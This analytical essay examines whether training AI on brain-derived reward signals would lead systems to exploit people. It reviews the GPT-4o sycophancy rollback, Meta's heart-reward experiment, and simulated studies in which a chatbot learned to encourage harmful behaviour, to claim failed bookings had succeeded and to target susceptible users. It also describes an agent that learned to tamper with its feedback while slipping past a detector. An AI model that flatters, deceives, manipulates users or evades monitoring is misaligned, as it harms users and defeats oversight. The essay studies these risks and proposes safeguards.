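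Tempting content can also be good. Suppose *v* rises with temptation, with *v* = 2 + *p*. As temptation increases, the benefit rises from 10 to a peak of about 14.7, where sessions average 12 items. If the platform keeps increasing temptation until engagement peaks, sessions average about 30 items and the benefit is zero again.

The model is theoretical and has not been fitted to data. It also assumes that people can predict how much a visit will benefit them, which is why their average benefit is never negative. Someone who misjudges the benefit could keep returning even though the visits leave them worse off.

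Whether neural reward would improve on session length depends largely on which of these quantities a decoder would pick up. A signal that tracked *v* would give developers the information that session length lacks, but one that tracked "wanting", in Berridge and Robinson's sense, would be closer to *p*, and training on it would lengthen the impulsive stretch.

### Effects on well-being

In experiments, people who gave up social media felt only slightly better on average, which suggests that feeds do not greatly harm the average user. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media were no less happy, and some were happier. Before the 2018 American midterm elections, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks, and their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. In a larger experiment before the 2020 election,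 six weeks without Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations, and six weeks without Instagram improved it by 0.04. A gain of 0.06 would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile.

These experiments removed the whole platform, including messages from friends, so they do not isolate the effect of the ranking. Andrew Guess and colleagues tested the ranking itself on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 election and published their results in 2023. According to Milli and colleagues, Guess's team found no significant effect on users' hostility towards the other party over periods of up to three months. But publishers and politicians kept writing for everyone else's ranked feeds, so the experiment could not detect any effect of the ranking on what people post.

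An average can also hide serious harm to a minority, and American courts have begun to hear such cases. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Instagram's owner, Meta, and Google's YouTube liable for harming Kaley, a 20-year-old woman. She had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and said the platforms had addicted her and contributed to depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, the jury found by a majority that both companies had designed their products negligently and failed to warn users. It awarded her $6 million, half of it as punishment, and assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta.

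The verdict concerned features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications. The judge told jurors to ignore the content of the posts, because US law largely shields platforms from liability for what users publish. The case was therefore about whether the design kept people scrolling, and it provides little evidence about which posts the ranking chose. Kaley's lawyers had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, according to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*.

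Meta blamed the plaintiff's troubled home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube said it was a video service more like television, and that she had averaged about a minute a day on its endless feed of short videos. The judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta had appealed by July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million on different grounds, for breaking the state's child exploitation laws.

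A jury's finding about one person does not show how often feeds cause such harm. The finding is consistent with the small average effects in the experiments, which mostly studied adults.

### Forecasting engagement from the brain

Brain activity in a small group can forecast what a much larger public will watch. In *Brain activity forecasts video engagement in an internet attention market*, Tong, Acikalin and colleagues (2020) scanned 40 people as they watched 32 clips from two popular science channels on YouTube, and analysed data from 36 of them. Participants could skip each clip after a few seconds.

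Activity in the nucleus accumbens during the first four seconds of a video correlated at 0.46 with the logarithm of its YouTube views per day. The participants' own choices and ratings did not forecast views. A model based on brain activity explained 28 per cent of the variation in views between videos.

Brain activity had less of an advantage in forecasting how much of each video the YouTube audience watched. The participants' own viewing times explained 35 per cent of the variation, and brain activity explained 16 per cent. Brain activity, viewing times and ratings together explained 51 per cent.

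Tong and colleagues interpret the accumbens response as a sign of excitement. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, which they associate with weighing value, did not predict either measure. If this holds more generally, the part of the signal that best predicts mass engagement is a quick reaction to a video's opening, before the viewer has had time to judge it, and an AI rewarded for that reaction would learn to write openings that grab attention.

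The study covers only 32 videos, and YouTube had counted their views before the scans took place, so "forecast" here means generalizing from a few people to many, not predicting the future. In *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025) compared the same scans with the choices of 992 new people online, and scans of people looking at crowdfunding appeals with the choices of another 2,956. Accumbens activity forecast both sets of choices, but the scanned participants' own choices did not do so reliably. The brain forecasts worked about equally well for online groups that differed from the scanned participants in age, income and other traits.

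By one estimate, scanning 20 to 25 people was enough. Because a panel this small might reveal what excites a large audience, neural reward is more practical, and also more attractive to a company that wants engagement.

*Can brain scans help retailers predict grocery sales?* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study that used similar methods to forecast sales of 56 products in a German chain with nearly 7,000 shops. Adding brain scans of 44 people reduced errors in forecasting sales per shop by 18 per cent, more than any other source of data the researchers added. The scans were poor at forecasting which products shop managers would stock, and a survey of 1,451 customers did better.

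EEG may also help predict audience engagement. Shestyuk, Kasinathan and colleagues (2019), in *Individual EEG measures of attention, memory, and motivation*, recorded 331 people watching television and linked their brain rhythms to national viewing figures and Twitter activity. The study compared only nine programmes, and some of the researchers worked for Nielsen, an audience-measurement company.

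None of these outcomes measures benefit. *Intersubject correlations in reward and mentalizing brain circuits separately predict persuasiveness* reports that similar brain responses across viewers, including in reward circuits, predicted how persuasive people found Islamic State propaganda videos.

### A predicted signal that did not forecast replays

Donoso's proposal would mostly rely on predicted brain responses, which may not forecast engagement as well as measured ones. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, tested this with TRIBE, Meta's model for predicting fMRI responses to video. They used it to predict how strongly each second would drive the cortex as a whole during the first 60 seconds of 48 YouTube videos. They then compared the resulting curve for each video with YouTube's graph of the moments viewers replay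 most.

After they corrected for the general tendency of some parts of a video, such as the opening, to attract more replays, the average correlation was 0.058 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.04 to 0.15). The soundtrack's loudness had a similar correlation, 0.04. Predictions for separate brain networks, and for the ventromedial prefrontal cortex alone, did no better.

A model trained on predicted brain activity learned the usual shape of a replay graph. It reached a correlation of 0.47 with replays in videos it had not seen, which seemed like a strong effect, but a rule that ignored the brain predictions and gave every video the average replay curve also reached 0.47.

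The result does not contradict the accumbens findings, for several reasons:

- Sahu and Pandey used only predictions for the surface of the cortex, which leaves out the accumbens.
- They mainly tested which moments within a video people replay, whereas Tong and colleagues tested which videos people watch. A comparison between whole videos also found nothing, but all 48 were already popular.
- Replays are a biased measure of interest, because people also go back to catch something they missed or jump to a chapter marker.
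- With 48 videos, the test could not rule out a correlation of about 0.1.

MemCrafter, which used TRIBE v2's predictions to make videos more memorable, shows that predicted cortical activity contains some information about viewers. But a strong predicted response does not necessarily mean an engaged viewer. A chatbot trained to maximize total predicted activity might therefore drift towards whatever outputs happen to raise the prediction, without becoming better or more addictive.

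### How far the comparison with feeds goes

Evidence from feeds with real users supports the argument's first three premises. Engagement can differ from what people want, some posts raise engagement without satisfying the reader, and an ordinary ranking system finds those posts without anyone intending to manipulate readers. Good motives at the company don't prevent this, since Facebook adopted its measure partly to improve well-being.

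The main difference is that a feed can only choose among posts people have already written, while a chatbot or video generator trained on a neural signal would produce the material itself. Facebook's ranking changed what was written only after publishers and political parties noticed what it rewarded and produced more of it. With a generator, training could adjust every sentence to raise the score, so the evidence from feeds may understate what a generator could do. But a chatbot usually answers a request, and people can judge better whether an answer helped than whether an hour of scrolling did.

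Neural signals also differ from behaviour in ways that could help or hurt. A comment earned 30 points whether its author was delighted or furious, while a good neural decoder might distinguish the two. However, people have much less control over their brain response to a provocative post than over whether they comment on it.

Feeds also learn from each user's behaviour and keep adjusting during use. Donoso's plan to train offline on paid raters lacks this closed loop, so the resulting model would be less able to find an individual's weaknesses. His later idea of neural interfaces that adapt a model to its user would restore the loop.

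Facebook's staff could see that angry reactions were raising posts' ranking scores, so they set the weight of those reactions to zero. If a neural decoder reduces excitement, amusement and outrage to a single number, its developers have no separate weight for outrage that they can change.

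## Have AI systems trained on approval or brain signals exploited them?

Chatbots trained on people's approval have learned to win that approval without helping them, both in experiments and in a product with hundreds of millions of users. No published experiment appears to have shown this in systems trained on brain signals. But so far those systems have mostly played simple games, moved a simulated robot arm or completed film reviews, so they had little opportunity to exploit anyone.

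### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like an answer. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update also changed the chatbot's memory and added fresher training data.

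The new version of ChatGPT flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also reinforced their doubts and anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to a Bloomberg report that *The User Is Always… a Genius!* summarizes, one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated feeling hungry and dizzy, and ChatGPT wrote them.

OpenAI had checked the model in several ways before launch:

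- Automated tests of its behaviour mostly gave good results, but none of the tests used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy.
- A small number of users tried the model, and they seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

The company trusted the users over the testers and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision. Its user trials measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it was checking the model partly with the kind of signal it had just trained the model to increase.

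The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Soon afterwards, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In the longer account, published on 2 May, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI described this as an early assessment and did not report a test that removed only the thumbs ratings, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

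Donoso's formula could fail in a similar way. OpenAI kept its older rewards when it added the new one, as Donoso would keep the raters' score, but the older rewards no longer had enough weight to prevent the failure.

### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

An experiment at Meta gives clearer evidence of causation, because its chatbots differed only in the weight on one reward. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to leave a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a reward model on a million answers to predict which would get a heart, then using it to train three versions of a Llama 3 chatbot with 70 billion parameters. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

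Meta randomly assigned users to the versions and tested each on at least a million prompts. Users gave hearts 9.7 per cent more often when the heart reward had a weight of 0.1, and 28 per cent more often when it had a weight of 0.3, than when there was no heart reward. The answers became more positive and bubbly. Helpfulness scores fell, especially with the higher weight, and safety scores fell by similar amounts with both weights.

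Too much optimization for hearts also led the model to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart when they end a conversation warmly, so goodbyes and hearts tend to occur together, but a goodbye does not make the preceding answer more useful. These lines are harmless trigger outputs, and training produced them despite a KL penalty and two competing rewards.

Across ten other versions of the chatbot that had not been trained for hearts, the reward model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real heart reactions. This accuracy on ordinary answers did not prevent the problem. Real users also left more hearts for the version that was trained for hearts, so it was not merely exploiting errors in the reward model.

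Hearts are somewhat related to satisfaction. New users who marked 10 percentage points more of the chatbot's answers with a heart on their first day had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week. But people can keep using a chatbot that does them no good, and Han and colleagues did not measure whether users were better off.

### Singling out the users who can be manipulated

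Researchers cannot ethically let a chatbot learn to manipulate real people, so Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Over several rounds, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open chatbot with safety training, talked with users played by language models. The users approved or disapproved of its replies, and training made the approved kinds of reply more likely. A separate model judged how harmful the replies were, so the experiment measured harm independently of the reward.

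There were four kinds of conversation:

- **Therapy.** A user describes a temptation, such as taking drugs, and approves of encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence.
- **Booking.** A user asks for a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
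- **Advice.** A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. In the simulation, users who try it have a good experience and then rate the chatbot more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
- **Politics.** A user reveals a political opinion in a question. The chatbot, which already tended to agree, learned to endorse even extreme views.

In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues then made only a small share of users susceptible, while the rest approved of good advice. Even when only 2 per cent were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful behaviour and give the others appropriate advice. It identified them from background information about their character, even when that information did not explicitly say they were gullible. Targeting them did not reduce its reward from the other 98 per cent, so it received more reward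 overall than it could by treating everyone well.

The remedies the researchers tried did not reliably work. Making standard safety examples up to 75 per cent of the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the chatbot's scores on safety benchmarks. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which often helped. In the booking conversations, however, the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to discourage people from booking, which is harder to detect.

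Benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to distinguish the harmful chatbots from the original. When only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the scores did not differ. When the chatbot was asked to reason before answering, it almost always justified its harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made users reward bad replies, and they concede that the advice scenario is unrealistic. The experiment shows what training does when such users exist, but it doesn't measure how common they are. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became harmful, so the results do not depend on one model. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Jiaxin Wen's team with human evaluators, in which RLHF led models to mislead people about whether the models'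 answers were correct.

They point out that paid raters have one advantage over users. A chatbot usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Donoso's offline training on paid raters would have the same advantage.

Real conversations suggest that some users approve of harmful replies. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined feedback on conversations with the potential to disempower users, for example by distorting their beliefs or values. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received thumbs-up ratings more often than average. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated better replies, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment. But a developer who trained on such ratings might well reward conversations that could disempower users.

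### When more optimization makes sycophancy worse

Training on approval does not always increase sycophancy. The chatbots that Wang, Du and colleagues trained did not become more sycophantic, though they had other serious faults. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive a condition for when sycophancy increases.

Take a message in which the user states a false belief. Let *g* be 1 if an answer agrees with the belief and 0 if it corrects it. As before, *s* is the total reward, β the weight of the KL penalty, and π\* the best policy, which multiplies each reference probability by *e*<sup>*s*/β</sup> and divides by *Z*. The average of *g* under π\* is therefore the reference model's average of *g* × *e*<sup>*s*/β</sup>, divided by *Z*. Subtracting the original average of *g* gives:

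$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(g,\; e^{s/\beta}\right)$$

Sycophancy rises exactly when the covariance is positive, meaning that agreement with the false belief tends to occur in the answers that training weights most heavily. If the reference model never agrees with the false belief, the covariance is zero and sycophancy does not change. The same formula applies to other behaviours and to any reward, including a neural one.

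Because the reward appears in an exponent, a few very high scores can make strong optimization increase a behaviour that weak optimization reduces. Suppose the reference model agrees with the user in 20 per cent of its answers, and every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing answers, 95 per cent score 0.8 and 5 per cent, the most charming ones, score 2. Agreeing answers then average only 0.86, and weak optimization, with β at 1, reduces their share to about 19 per cent. A cautious trial run would therefore suggest that the reward discourages sycophancy. But stronger optimization raises the share to 44 per cent with β at 0.25, and to more than 99 per cent with β at 0.1.

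Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a previous one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Open reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring of several answers, choosing from a larger set increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others.

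People may reward an AI for agreeing with a mistaken claim because agreement feels supportive, or because they believe the claim too. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared belief matters most when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as ChatGPT's users do. A brain signal recorded from the user would also reward such agreement if it registered the user's pleasure at being told they were right.

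Feedback may not be the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites one study that found it in models before any training on feedback, although another researcher could not reproduce this on OpenAI's models. The experiments on optimization still show that feedback strengthens an existing tendency.

### Error signals as reward

The longest-running work on brain signals as reward uses the brain's response to mistakes. When someone sees a machine make an error, the voltage at their scalp changes briefly, usually within about half a second. EEG can detect this change, called an error-related potential. A decoder classifies each moment as an error or not, and the learning algorithm treats detected errors as a penalty.

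In 2010, Iñaki Iturrate, Luis Montesano and Javier Minguez recorded people's EEG as they watched a robot carry out a task correctly or incorrectly. They could distinguish different sizes of error in single attempts, and they used the decoded signals as reward for learning similar tasks. In 2020, Duo Xu and colleagues applied error-related potentials to three simple navigation games. A decoder trained on one game also worked on the others, and the feedback helped agents learn faster. Other researchers have since used these signals with simulated robots.

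An error signal is in some ways a safer reward than a pleasure signal. Once an agent stops making visible mistakes, it cannot earn more reward, so training gives it no incentive to seek ever stronger reactions. The player also does not have to press a button.

But the signal appears only when the person notices a mistake. A chatbot trained to avoid triggering it could gain by hiding its errors, much as Williams and colleagues' booking assistant did. The brain response also tends to be smaller when errors are frequent, because the observer expects them, so an agent that failed consistently might receive smaller penalties. Neither strategy helps much in a game where the observer sees the whole board and the agent can only choose which way to move.

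### Blood-flow signals and a robot arm

fNIRS is slower than EEG and tolerates movement better. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, used it to record 25 people who watched or controlled software agents. The agents played two video games, Lunar Lander and Flappy Bird, or moved a simulated robot arm. In the watching sessions, the researchers made the agents fail at times, so they knew when each agent was performing well.

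Decoders then classified performance as good or bad. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of cases a classifier finds with how often the cases it flags are correct, was 0.67, against 0.50 for chance. With three levels of performance, the score was 0.46, against 0.33 for chance. The decoders hardly worked on people whose data was not used in training, scoring from 0.44 to 0.54 on the two-level task. After further training on a fifth of the new person's data, they reached only 0.52 to 0.57.

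No agent learned from the signals in that study. In the follow-up, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, used recordings from 21 of these sessions' participants to train a simulated arm to pick up a cube. The recordings came from earlier sessions, so nobody was in a closed loop with the robot. The researchers tried adding the decoded signal in three places:

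- in the reward itself
- in the priority the robot gave to each past experience when learning from it again
- in its estimates of how much future reward each action would bring

Changing the estimates made the robot learn faster, and changing the priorities helped a little. Changing the reward had almost no effect. When the researchers corrupted the decoder's output, most of the benefit disappeared, which suggests that it came from the signal. They did not compare the signal with explicit feedback such as button presses.

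The decoder had learned to recognize whether the robot's action was good by the standards of a nearly optimal program. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that these standards may differ from the viewer's own judgement. The robot also kept its ordinary reward for completing the task, and a neural reward that barely affects behaviour cannot corrupt it much.

### Film reviews from EEG

Language models have also learned from brain recordings. In *Cognitive Feedback*, Harada and Oseki (2025) used existing EEG recordings of 12 people reading 400 sentences from film reviews. They trained a decoder to use the text and the EEG to pick the more positive of two sentences. It was right 82.9 per cent of the time, compared with 79.3 per cent for a decoder that used only the text and 75.4 per cent for one that received random noise in place of the EEG. The EEG helped, but most of the information came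 from the text.

GPT-2-large, a small model from 2019, was trained on the decoder's choices to write positive reviews. The training used direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse texts without a separate reward model. On the same 506 pairs, the EEG-based choices worked about as well as explicit human ratings, or slightly better. GPT-4o judged which reviews were more positive.

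The trained model wrote positive text even when it should not have. Given an opening that asked whether anyone really needed a 77-minute film, it answered "Absolutely!" and continued with praise. Harada and Oseki counted this as success because positive text was their aim. Someone who wanted an honest review would have been worse off, but the experiment could not have detected this. The decoder's training labels recorded only whether each sentence was positive, neutral or negative, so the decoder did not measure what the 12 readers preferred either.

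### Could these experiments have revealed exploitation?

The image generator built by Zhang, Shen and colleagues is the only system in the table below that responded to a live brain signal:

| Experiment | People recorded | Decoder's score | What the decoder predicted | Live closed loop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game and robot recordings, Santaniello and colleagues | 25 | F1 of 0.67, near chance for new people | Agent's performance | No, and no agent trained |
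| Robot training, Santaniello and colleagues | 21 | F1 of 0.67 to 0.72 | Robot's performance | No |
| Film reviews, Harada and Oseki | 12 | 82.9% correct | Positive sentiment | No |
| Image generation, Zhang and colleagues | 10 | About 81% correct | Button presses for satisfaction | Yes, but no model trained |

To exploit a signal, a system has to produce outputs, receive scores for them and change its later outputs in response. Harada and Oseki's model could not do this because it learned from sentences that people had written, and the decoder never scored the model's own sentences. The robot tried new movements but received neural feedback only on the recorded ones. Zhang and colleagues' system got a new reading for each new image, but the next user started with the same image generator.

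By comparison, Han and colleagues report that Meta's chatbot was trained for about 10,000 steps, with batches of 128 and four candidate answers at a time. If each item in a batch was a separate prompt, training involved scoring about 5 million answers. A person who spent 30 seconds reading each one in a scanner would need about 43,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work. Training on a predicted brain signal would remove this limit, but none of the four experiments did so.

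The systems also had few outputs that could have affected anyone. A robot arm that picks up a cube, for example, cannot flatter its viewer or keep them in suspense. Zhang and colleagues' generator had a much wider range and could in principle have produced shocking or erotic images. But it stopped rewriting once the decoder's output met the stopping criterion, so it was not rewarded for finding the strongest possible response.

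Even a system that exploited its signal might have appeared to succeed in these experiments, because none of them asked people later whether they were glad to have seen an output, or measured any other benefit apart from the task. Williams and colleagues could detect manipulation only because they measured harm separately from approval.

Error-related potentials can speed up learning in a simple game, and EEG can help label sentences, without any obvious side effects. These modest uses count against the claim that every system trained on a brain signal will quickly go wrong. They also reveal a practical obstacle, since a chatbot could learn little, whether useful or harmful, from a decoder that barely works on new people.

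These results are much weaker evidence about stronger optimization. In the sycophancy example above, weak optimization slightly reduced the share of bad answers, but strong optimization made almost all the answers bad. Rare triggers are also easy to miss. If someone sees 130 randomly chosen images and none is a trigger, triggers could still make up more than 2 per cent of the generator's output, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

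The small number of participants also makes exploitation easier to miss. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to manipulate the 2 per cent of its users who were susceptible. If 2 per cent of people were similarly susceptible to a system trained on brain signals, a random group of ten would have only an 18 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a group of 25 would have a 40 per cent chance.

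## Which safeguards would weaken the effect, and what would they cost?

Developers could optimize less strongly for a neural signal, use it for something other than reward, or delay feedback until people know how things turned out. Each safeguard protects only some of the links between welfare and reward, and most remove part of the signal's appeal. Researchers have tested several of them with ratings or simulated rewards, but apparently none with a chatbot trained on brain data.

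### Optimizing less

Limits on optimization don't repair any particular link in the chain. They reduce the damage from a fault anywhere in it.

A stronger KL penalty limits improvements as well as triggers. Suppose a trigger scores 0.6 above a plain answer and a truly better answer scores 0.3 above it. Doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the trigger's growth in probability, relative to the plain answer, from about 400-fold to 20-fold, and the better answer's from 20-fold to 4.5-fold. Lowering α is more selective because it weakens the neural signal but not the raters' score.

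Early stopping ends training before the policy has moved far. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty affected true quality in much the same way. Knowing when to stop is hard. The model trained on legal questions got worse while its reward was still rising, so only someone who checked its answers could have noticed. With neural reward, that check would need a measure of benefit that doesn't come from the decoder.

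Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, comes with a guarantee. The system ranks possible outputs by their score and picks one at random from the best fraction *q*, without favouring the very best. With *q* at 0.1, it could write 1,000 answers and choose at random from the top 100. This makes any output at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the reference model, however high its score. So for any kind of harm *c* that is never negative:

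$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[c]$$

The developers don't need to know what the harm is. They only need the reference model to cause little of it. In the earlier example, one output in a thousand was a trigger with a signal of 8 and a true value of −2. Quantilization would give these results:

| Fraction sampled from (*q*) | Share of triggers | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|
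| 0.1 | 1% | 1.21 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 1.52 |
| 0.002 | 50% | 0.19 |
| 0.001 | 100% | −2.00 |

The method works well while *q* is much larger than the share of triggers, but developers may not know that share. It also does not protect against common faults. If the reference model flatters users in a fifth of its answers, then with *q* at 0.1 the guarantee permits flattery in every selected answer. The guarantee also weakens if developers repeatedly train a new reference model on the selected answers. After three rounds with the same *q*, an output can become 1,000 times as common.

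### Using the signal for something other than reward

A reward grows with every increase in the signal, while a veto only discards outputs whose reading falls on the wrong side of a threshold, such as those that cause distress. If 80 per cent of the reference model's answers pass, filtering makes each passing answer at most 1.25 times as common, and thrilling answers get no larger an increase than dull ones.

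A veto can discard honest bad news, such as advice that a symptom needs urgent attention. And if developers train the system against the veto, it may learn to get past it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tested this in a virtual world where an agent collected apples and the distance between two blocks recorded its feedback. The agent could raise the reading by moving the blocks. A detector penalized this tampering and ended the episode when its confidence passed a threshold. It stopped 98 per cent of episodes with an agent that had not trained against it. An agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered without being stopped in 46 per cent of episodes.

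*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) compares training against a weak monitor to breeding antibiotic-resistant bacteria. A neural veto would be safer if developers used it only after training, to filter answers or decide whether to release a model.

Developers could also use the neural signal to weight ratings. If a rater's EEG suggests fatigue or uncertainty, they would give that rating less weight when training the reward model. An exciting answer would then receive no reward unless someone preferred it. But weighting can overturn the majority's preference. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer a plain answer and 40 per cent a thrilling one, and the decoder misclassifies excitement as confidence. If the second group's ratings then count double, the thrilling answer wins by 80 to 60. Capping the ratio between the largest and smallest weights would limit this effect.

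The most cautious way to use brain recordings is to decide when to ask raters a follow-up question. When a rater approves of an answer but their brain activity shows signs of conflict, developers could ask what bothered them and train on the reply. This best protects the link between brain activity and welfare, because raters interpret their own reactions. But it takes more of their time, and it doesn't help with reactions they can't explain, which are among the best reasons to record brain activity.

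### Recorded responses or a closed loop

Offline training mainly protects against planned tampering. Everitt and colleagues, who used causal diagrams to analyse reward tampering, point out that an agent can tamper when it acts in the same environment that computes its reward. A chatbot that trains on recordings can't raise its reward by moving a user's headset or drugging the user.

Offline training leaves the predictor's errors uncorrected. Closed-loop training, which measures the person's responses to the system's outputs, would reveal when a phrase the predictor overrates has no effect. But it would also train the system to find whatever does affect the person, and give it time to change them.

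As a compromise, developers could train in rounds. In each round, they would train against a fixed predictor, stop, record new people's brain responses to the new answers, and update the predictor before continuing. Showing 500 answers to each of 25 people for 30 seconds per answer would take about 104 hours of scanning, far less than recording a response to every training answer.

Triggers are also easier to find after training than before. A trigger that appeared in one answer in a thousand before training may appear in 13 per cent of them afterwards. A random sample of 50 answers would then miss it only about one time in a thousand. The developers would still have to recognize it as harmful, which they could not do from the brain response alone.

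### Several decoders, and a measure kept out of training

An ensemble of decoders helps protect the step that turns a recording into a score. Suppose four of five decoders give an answer 0.5, and the fifth gives it 5 because of a clenched jaw. The average is 1.4, which is higher than the average for a good answer that all five score at 1. If the reward is instead the lowest of the five scores, the good answer gets 1 and the other gets 0.5.

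Thomas Coste and colleagues tested such rules on language models in 2023, using a larger reward model as the standard of quality. Taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, nearly eliminated overoptimization in best-of-*n* sampling and reduced it in reinforcement learning. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found the same year, in *Helping or Herding?*, that their ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the reward models shared some errors.

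Decoders trained on the same recordings and button presses would probably share errors. Developers could reduce the overlap by using different people, instruments and labels for each decoder, but they would have to collect more data. Even perfect decoders would all give a high score to an answer that does excite the brain but doesn't help the reader. Taking the lowest of the decoders' scores also penalizes excellent answers that are unusual.

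Developers use a held-out measure to check the system, never to train it. It could be another kind of recording, but a measure of the outcome, such as whether the advice solved the problem, would share fewer errors with the decoder. The measure loses its independence if developers use it repeatedly to choose between models, because picking the best of 20 training runs by that measure is best-of-20 sampling on it.

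### Feedback after the consequences

A person who has just read an answer has to guess how useful it will be, and the answer influences that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), which collects feedback after the evaluator has learned the answer's consequences. Because waiting for real consequences is slow and sometimes harmful, a language model simulates them.

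In the main experiment, a chatbot advises a shopper who wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot has a table of three products' features, but the shopper must ask about them. The shopper's true utility is:

- 0 if they buy nothing
- −1 if the product lacks the required feature
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price they paid

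Language models played the shoppers and evaluators during training. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily while utility fell below zero. One chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution. With hindsight feedback, given after evaluators learned whether the purchase met the requirement, satisfaction and utility both rose.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to use chatbots trained in the two ways. These people rated their chatbot once after deciding what to buy and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then return it:

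| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so an ordinary user test would not have shown the difference. The first ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback did not correlate significantly with utility.

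The benefit also seemed to extend beyond shopping. On separate tests, hindsight training raised a model's average score for avoiding made-up claims from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate feedback left it at 0.43. Sycophancy changed little in either case.

The method works because the chatbot's claims don't affect the simulated outcome. For example, lying about a television's resolution doesn't change the television that arrives. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulator makes mistakes, as long as the chatbot's words cannot influence those mistakes. However, the experiment suited the method well because a table determined whether each purchase succeeded. Nobody has such a table for whether a conversation about grief helped, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of consequences need more elaborate simulation.

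With neural reward, hindsight feedback would mean recording the person's brain when they learn the outcome, which could catch disappointment that the first recording missed. But if the signal follows prediction errors, the chatbot could earn reward by criticizing good products beforehand so that they pleasantly surprise the person. Developers would have to count the earlier drop in expectation too, or ask the person for a considered rating instead of recording their reaction.

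### Approval before the consequences

Farquhar and colleagues take almost the opposite approach. They worry about plans that look good by their results because they have corrupted the way people judge results. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), trains an agent to maximize only the reward for its current step:

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^{I} + r^{A}$$

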